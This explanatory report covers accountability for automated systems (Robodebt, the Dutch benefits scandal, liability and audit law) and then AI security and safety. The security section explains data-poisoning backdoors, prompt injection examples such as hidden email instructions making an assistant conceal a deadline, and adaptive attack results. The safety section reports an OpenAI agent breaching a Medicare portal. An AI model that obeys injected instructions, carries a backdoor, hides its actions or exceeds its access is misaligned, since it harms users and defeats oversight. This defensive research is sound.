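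The anti-corruption commission referred no one for prosecution. It said there was too little admissible evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, because criminal courts cannot use key statements people made during its investigation. The trade-off may be unavoidable, because an inquiry that can compel answers will learn more, but prosecutors may be unable to use what it learns.

The new settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026, provides up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of the earlier A$112 million and the refunds of what the government had collected. People the government took money from can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving further loss. Those who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show the demand harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can apply for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also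 covers people who became psychiatrically ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation. As of October 2026, Services Australia expected the fixed payments to go out between that month and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). It expected the first individually assessed payments to follow in mid-2028, when some victims will have waited 13 years from the start of the scheme.

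Accountability for Robodebt was slow and partial. The public has an explanation, and victims have received refunds and are due more compensation. But the misfeasance claim never went to trial, and taxpayers are covering the cost. This is less unfair than it may seem, since no official could personally pay A$475 million. Making the state liable for its employees' actions means victims can be paid, but it does little to deter the employees.

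### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM, summed up the main message of the Robodebt Royal Commission as "There should have been a human in the loop". A person comparing payslips with the computer's averages might well have caught the error. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, however, officials reviewed flagged cases without knowing the reasons for the scores, which suggests that a human reviewer is not always enough.

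From the mid-2000s to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of abusing childcare benefits, and often demanded that they repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, it used a model trained on past cases to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International found that lacking Dutch nationality raised a parent's risk score.

The model was only part of the cause. The tax authority interpreted the law so strictly that a parent who could not account for a small share of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court, to which parents could appeal, upheld this ruinous interpretation for years, until October 2019. The model helped determine which parents were harmed, but a parent picked at random would have faced the same demand.

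A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. But an election was already due in March, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won it and formed another government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and later €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The government offered €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but had to examine tens of thousands of applications to decide who qualified.

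### Making companies pay

The most direct remedy is to let people sue when a system harms them. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel.

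British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal member understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. This defence was an example of Nissenbaum's third barrier. The tribunal member called it a remarkable submission, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

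The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was easy to prove because Moffatt had a screenshot of the false statement, had relied on it, and knew exactly how much he had lost. By contrast, someone whose welfare claim or job application gets a low score usually never sees the score.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, tests whether a company that supplies hiring software can be held liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. American discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents. Workday says it is none of these because it only supplies software, while its customers set job requirements and decide whom to hire.

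In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, but she allowed Mobley to argue that it was the employers' agent. He had alleged that employers used Workday's software to reject applicants, a job a person used to do. If a supplier could never be liable for this work, employers could weaken the law by delegating it. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday told the court that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned, so a very large number of people could be entitled to join.

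Those rulings only allowed Mobley's claims to go forward. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and Mobley still has to prove that it does. But the agency ruling makes the problem of many hands less useful as a defence, because a court could hold the supplier liable without finding that the supplier alone made the decision.

European Union member states must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complicated that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence.

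The directive has no track record yet, and it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A person who loses only a job offer or a benefit payment cannot claim compensation under it, so it will help far more with accidents than with bias. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

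### Audits required by law

Victims can sue only if they know that something went wrong. An audit, a structured test of a system against a stated standard, can reveal unfair treatment that no applicant could detect alone. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

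The auditor compares selection rates. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.75, and the employer must publish this ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio. It relies on embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer whose audit turns out badly therefore has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues chose their title because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report means a violation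 or a tool outside the law.

The city has done little to find out. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and most calls about hiring tools never reached the right department.

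The audits of commercial face analysis by Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji did better than New York's law, although they had no legal force. Outsiders chose the products, named the companies and later retested the products, and error rates fell. New York let employers decide whether the law applied to them and waited for complaints from people who had little way of knowing that a tool had rejected them. The law's failure is evidence against this design but not against compulsory audits in general.

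### Duties set by regulators

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates systems before anyone is harmed. It classes many systems used in hiring, policing and public benefits as high-risk. Their makers must assess the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them, and public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. Someone affected by an important decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Companies that break the high-risk rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

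These duties would have addressed several of the failures in the Dutch case. An inspector who knew only that a claimant had scored 0.71 would no longer be an adequate safeguard, and the claimant would have a right to be told more than the score. The Act might not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

The EU has postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. It did so mainly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. In the meantime, people whom these systems assess have to rely on older laws on data protection and discrimination.

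The United States has moved further away from this kind of oversight. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even when nobody intended to discriminate. This matters for algorithms because developers rarely intend the gaps that auditors find. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*). According to the order, the doctrine pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued, and so conflicts with equal treatment of individuals.

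In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. In January 2026 the housing department proposed withdrawing its own rule on discriminatory effects. Private employment lawsuits can continue because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But they are a weak substitute for federal enforcement. A federal agency can demand an employer's records on its own initiative, while a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination, find a lawyer and survive a motion to dismiss before seeing any records.

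### The strike on a school in Minab

None of these remedies covers military AI very well. At the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran in February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. US officials quoted in the press have blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

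AI's role in the strike has not been established. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If an outdated record listed the school as a military site, people could have made the same mistake without AI. If software proposed the target and an officer approved it after a glance, the system's design and the pace of the campaign would matter much more.

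A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at once, so this does not show how long anyone spent on the school, but it is a good reason to ask. Amodei says that a human decides, but an officer without the time or information to disagree would still be in the position Elish describes.

The families in Minab have no obvious way to get an answer. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and American law lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence but makes exceptions for combat and for injuries suffered abroad. The families depend on the Pentagon to publish what it found, or on Congress to make it do so.

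## Security: attacks on AI systems and the defences against them

Liability gives a company a reason to repair its system, but a repair is less likely to last when somebody wants the system to fail. Suppose the invented city corrects its welfare model's mistakes about self-employed claimants. Unlike those claimants, a fraudster whose trick stops working will look for a new way to confuse the model. Security is harder to test than bias or ordinary safety because a test covers only the attacks somebody has already thought of, and the next attacker can choose a different one.

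Criminals' use of AI to carry out attacks is a separate subject, because the target is usually an ordinary computer network. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen AI tools exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, but had seen no new kinds of weakness. The agency thought good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The tools were also easy to detect, though later ones may not be. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that a week later the agency warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability", after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The earlier finding describes that autumn's attacks and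 may not hold for later ones.

### Small changes that add up

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would see no difference. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered the best-known explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They started with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a number called a weight and adds up the results.

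Suppose an attacker shifts every input by the same small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift then raises the score. If the model has *n* inputs, the total effect is

change in score = ε × *n* × average absolute weight

A linear model that scores pictures of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, might have weights with an average absolute value of 0.01. Shifting each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, a change nobody would notice, raises it by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0. If the model's scores normally lie between 0 and 1, that is enough to turn the lowest score into the highest.

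Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because about half of the shifts raise it and half lower it, and they mostly cancel. If all the weights are the same size, the typical change is about 0.01, a hundred times smaller than the attacker's. A model can therefore tolerate random noise, such as dust on a lens, and still fail when someone chooses the changes deliberately.

The effect of small changes also depends on how many inputs a model has. A photograph or a sound recording has many thousands, so tiny changes across them can add up to a large change in the model's output. A welfare model that uses 15 facts has far fewer inputs to change, so a claimant who wants a lower score usually has to lie substantially about one of them.

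This arithmetic shows that tiny changes can be enough, but it may not be the right explanation for deep neural networks, which are linear only in patches. If it were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same patch. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lay in different patches, and that the network was less linear in the attacker's direction than in a random direction. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that even linear models don't always have the problem, and reviews several rival explanations. One is that networks use patterns that are too faint for people to see but help to tell a cat from a dog. If so, training a model for accuracy alone will not remove the weakness, because these patterns make it more accurate.

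The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the model to label them correctly. It helps, but progress has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reported that their best model labelled 74 percent of images correctly under attack, on a standard set of small photographs where accuracy without an attack is close to 100 percent. They expected that even with larger models and more data, accuracy under attack would rise no higher than about 90 percent, partly because some attacks alter a picture so much that people mislabel it too. Many other defences looked better at first, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break defences published at the leading conferences.

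The practical danger of an attack depends on how the attacker gets input to the model. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel, while someone walking past a camera has to cope with the camera's angle, the light and the distance.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere with a model during training. Developers train language models on text from the web, some of which anyone can edit. An attacker who plants documents there might give the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the phrase.

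Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which is more than most attackers could plant.

An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute undermined the assumption that attackers must poison a fixed share of a model's training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed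 with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

The likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of selected examples. In the fine-tuning tests, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

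These results show that a large training set offers less protection than researchers had supposed, but not that anyone can corrupt a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas an attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and did not test complicated backdoors, such as one that makes an agent leak files in certain circumstances. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the further training that companies do before release. Earlier studies of that question disagree, and in the German experiment more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation, though nothing in the trend suggests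 that greater size would protect them.

Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has one advantage against data poisoning, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect the data and examine the model before releasing it. Once the model is in use, the attacker can study the defences before choosing an attack.

### One channel for instructions and data

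Prompt injection exploits the way a language model receives its input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC article, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Many websites used to join their own commands and their visitors' entries into a single line of code. An intruder could type a command into a box meant for a surname, and the database would carry it out. Developers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database treats the entry only as data.

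Language models receive instructions and data through a single channel. When the invented city asks a model to summarise a claimant's letter, the model receives the city's instruction and the letter as one sequence of tokens and predicts what should come next. If the letter contains an instruction to describe the file as complete, nothing in the model's design marks that instruction as data.

Developers can label the letter as untrusted and train the model to give the city's instruction priority. This makes the model less likely to obey the letter, but the model learned to respect the label only from examples, so an attacker can look for wording they did not cover. Blocking suspicious phrases has the same limitation, because attackers can rephrase a command in endless ways. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they eliminated the database attack, and advises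 readers to distrust any product that claims to stop it. In a May 2025 article on training Gemini to ignore injected instructions, Google DeepMind (2025) had already acknowledged that "no model is completely immune".

### Limiting what an agent can do

A model that only writes summaries can do limited damage. A false summary might mislead a caseworker, but the caseworker still has the letter. An agent with access to accounts is more dangerous. If the city lets the model update bank details and send emails, instructions in a letter could make it redirect another family's payments or send that family's bank statements to a stranger. David C advises planning for the worst thing an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

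The victim of an indirect prompt injection may not notice the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give the example of an assistant that checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. Hidden instructions in a marketing email cause the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal list of emails and misses the deadline. The problem would be visible in a log of the agent's actions, but such logs are usually too long for people to check.

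Since the model can't be relied on to refuse, it is safer to limit what it can do if it obeys. David C recommends a rule, proposed by Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than an outsider while it is processing that outsider's text. A claimant can't change another family's bank details, so the model that reads claimants' letters shouldn't be able to either. If a letter asks for a change to the claimant's own details, the model can pass the request to an official, who confirms it with the claimant by phone.

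In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, built CaMeL, a stricter version of this idea. It works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone, before any model reads outside text. A separate model without access to tools then reads the text, and ordinary code checks where each piece of information came from before allowing an action. In their tests, an agent using CaMeL completed 77 percent of its tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected one. Performance drops most when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads, as in "do whatever this email asks".

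Ordinary code can also check what a model produces. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defences against more than 20,000 attacks, with an AI attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a program that checked each answer before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This success may not carry over to other kinds of harm, because a program can find a known secret in an answer much more easily than it can recognise a misleading summary.

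These limits reduce what an attacker gains by fooling the model. None of them would stop the line in the claimant's letter from distorting the summary, so the caseworker still has to read the letter when the decision matters.

### Attack rates in the laboratory

Most of the evidence about prompt injection comes from laboratory tests, which are the weakest guide to how often it causes harm. Public competitions are somewhat better, because many people with different ideas try to break the same systems. When researchers find a flaw in a product, it shows that real users were exposed, but it takes a confirmed attack to show that someone exploited a flaw.

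The result of a laboratory test depends heavily on the attacker. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker sees what happened and tries again. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's restrictions. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Static attacks succeeded against this defence as rarely as 1 percent of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

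The gap between static and adaptive attacks is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over several defences on one small model, the best static attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time and the best adaptive attacks 41.8 percent.

Developers now use AI attackers to strengthen their own models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model and several defending models together. The attacker earned rewards for successful prompt injections, and the defenders earned them for resisting while still finishing their tasks, since a model that ignored everything it read would be secure but useless. The attacker learned to reliably break OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, found more working attacks than human competitors had, and fooled an AI running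 a real vending machine. OpenAI used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, which was then its most resistant model. Wallace and colleagues still describe the problem as "far from solved".

Google DeepMind published the most recent adaptive test in November 2026, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The test used 100 invented tasks for AI assistants, each with an instruction planted in the material the assistant would read. In one task, the user asks for help booking a tutoring session, and the planted text tries to make the assistant record a blood pressure reading. A group of 16 AI agents carried out the attacks, sharing notes and making up to 320 attempts per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which a model resisted every attempt.

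| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon had no failures against the weaker attacker but failed in 34 of the 100 tasks when the attacker was a group of agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself. A developer who reports a low attack success rate therefore also needs to state how strong the attacker was and how many attempts it had. Better models will also make better attackers, so a resistance score can go out of date even if the tested model does not change.

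The last three models in the table, all open-weight, do well on tests of general ability but resisted almost none of the attacks, so ability alone evidently does not protect a model. A company that picks one of them to save money may need much stricter limits on what its agents can do.

The test overstates the danger to Google's customers in two ways. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, and they deliberately used harmless instructions, so a model's ability to spot harmful requests could not help it. In a separate test, they left the surrounding defences on for Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the weaker models. An attacker running on GLM-5.3 succeeded in only 6 of 80 tasks, with 25 attempts at each. That attacker was weaker and had fewer attempts than the one in the first test, so it is unclear how much of the drop in successful attacks came from the defences.

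### Public competitions

In competitions, people attack models for prize money. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a month-long contest in 2025 in which competitors made more than 2 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. About 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every agent failed at least once.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a later contest limited to attacks that hide instructions in emails, files, web pages and other outside material. An attack succeeded if it made the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave that action out of its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts, roughly 3 percent, succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with 0.5 percent of attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least, with 8.5 percent.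 More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

If every attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 150 attempts would succeed at least once about 53 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but successes in the contest kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. However, competitors could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to cause, while an outsider who emails a stranger's assistant usually knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

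Models have improved since then. Kurakin and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, in which attacks from the contest succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Because the attacks were old, this result measures whether developers have dealt with known attacks. The 34 failures in Google DeepMind's own adaptive test are a better guide to what a determined attacker with a strong model could do.

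### Flaws in products and attacks in use

Researchers have found exploitable flaws in AI products already in use. In 2025 the security company Tenable found three in Google's Gemini assistant, including one that could have let an attacker obtain a user's saved information and location. Google has fixed all three. The same year, researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. The number of flaws found depends largely on how many people are looking for them.

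Confirmed attacks are harder to find, and some of the clearest are fairly minor. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported that 17 research papers, by authors at 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. These were attempts at prompt injection, but nobody knows whether they led to better reviews.

A more serious case, in February 2026, involved Cline, an AI coding tool. Its makers sorted users' problem reports with a language model that could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that anyone could hijack the model through the title of a report and then reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. The makers repaired the sorting system but failed to revoke one of the credentials properly. Eight days after Khan's disclosure, an intruder who had apparently exploited the same weakness used that credential to publish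 an altered version of Cline that secretly installed another AI agent. Developers downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times before Cline's makers withdrew it. The intruder would not have had this way in if the model that read strangers' reports had been unable to run commands.

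## Safety: accidents in ordinary use

An AI agent can break into a computer system without an attacker directing it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal while researching medical spending. Nobody had hijacked the agent, so its behaviour was a safety failure, although the portal also had a security flaw.

Accidents can happen in at least four ways. Conditions may differ from those in the training data, as when thousands of self-employed people in the invented city file claims during a recession. The objective may be a poor proxy for the real goal, as when hospital software ranks patients by cost instead of illness. People may trust a system more than its record justifies and stop checking it. An agent may have more access than its task requires, so its mistakes affect systems it didn't need to use.

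### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can damage the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a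 perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

At the alert level examined, the model missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67 percent. It still raised alerts for 6,971 hospital stays, only 12 percent of which involved sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to find each one.

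Epic had defined sepsis differently rather than miscalculated, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The company's developers identified cases from hospital bills and dated the onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which is a poor proxy for sepsis itself, although the patients who most needed an alert were those whose doctors had not recognised it.

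The model's accuracy also depended on where hospitals used it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two county emergency departments the model caught only 14.7 percent of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero.

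In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The new version did better than the old one at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly twice the old version's precision, but most alerts were still false.

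The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than it expected, even after adjusting the model. The test also left out 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases at each site because the patients became ill within the first hour, before a blood count was available. It measured the accuracy of the predictions, not whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 still used the old one.

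### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls of AI medical devices are a broader source of evidence, though a recall can concern a faulty label as well as a dangerous error. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation. The most common type of problem reported for the recalled devices concerned how people used them, ahead of software faults.

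Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices that had no clinical performance study, compared with 2.6 percent of those that had one. This suggests that testing before release prevents some failures, but the devices also differed in other ways. The recall rate was 12.1 percent for products that combine software with hardware and 2.1 percent for software sold alone. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the estimated benefit of a clinical study was smaller and uncertain.

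The monitoring has large gaps. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of problem reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found no matching entry for 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers recalled, though some reports may have used different product names. The databases also don't record how often clinicians use each device, so nobody can use them to calculate a rate of harm.

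Evidence is already lacking when a medical device goes on sale, because the FDA usually requires only that a new device be substantially equivalent to an existing one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that almost none of these products have been studied to see whether patients do better. A device that has never harmed anyone may still fail to help patients.

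### The Uber crash and misplaced trust

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path.

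Uber relied on the safety driver to deal with such failures, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The crash therefore involved both a situation the designers had not prepared for and misplaced trust in the driver to catch the software's mistakes.

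Experts also place too much trust in automated advice. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 46 percent. This was a laboratory exercise, and radiologists may be more careful with real patients.

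*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, warns that many drivers put too much trust in the partial automation in ordinary cars, which requires them to stay alert. A driverless taxi avoids this problem because nobody in it is expected to supervise, but its software has to cope with every failure that a driver would have caught.

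### Robotaxi crash rates

The best evidence about driverless taxis concerns Waymo, the only major operator that regularly publishes its driverless mileage. The latest peer-reviewed study from the company's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It compares Waymo's cars with human-driven vehicles of the same types on the same types of road in the same cities. Crashes with reported injuries were significantly less common for Waymo, and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less common.

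Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared the crash rates of driverless vehicles and human drivers for IIHS, which American insurers fund. They have submitted the work to a journal. The driverless vehicles covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The comparison group, all human drivers in the same urban areas and years, drove about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. The table shows how many vehicles were involved in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

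| Area | Waymo, all crashes | Human drivers, all crashes | Waymo, injury crashes | Human drivers, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. It would still have been about 67 percent lower if human drivers had divided their miles among the four cities as Waymo did, so the different mix of cities does not explain the gap. The figure for Austin is based on only two Waymo crashes.

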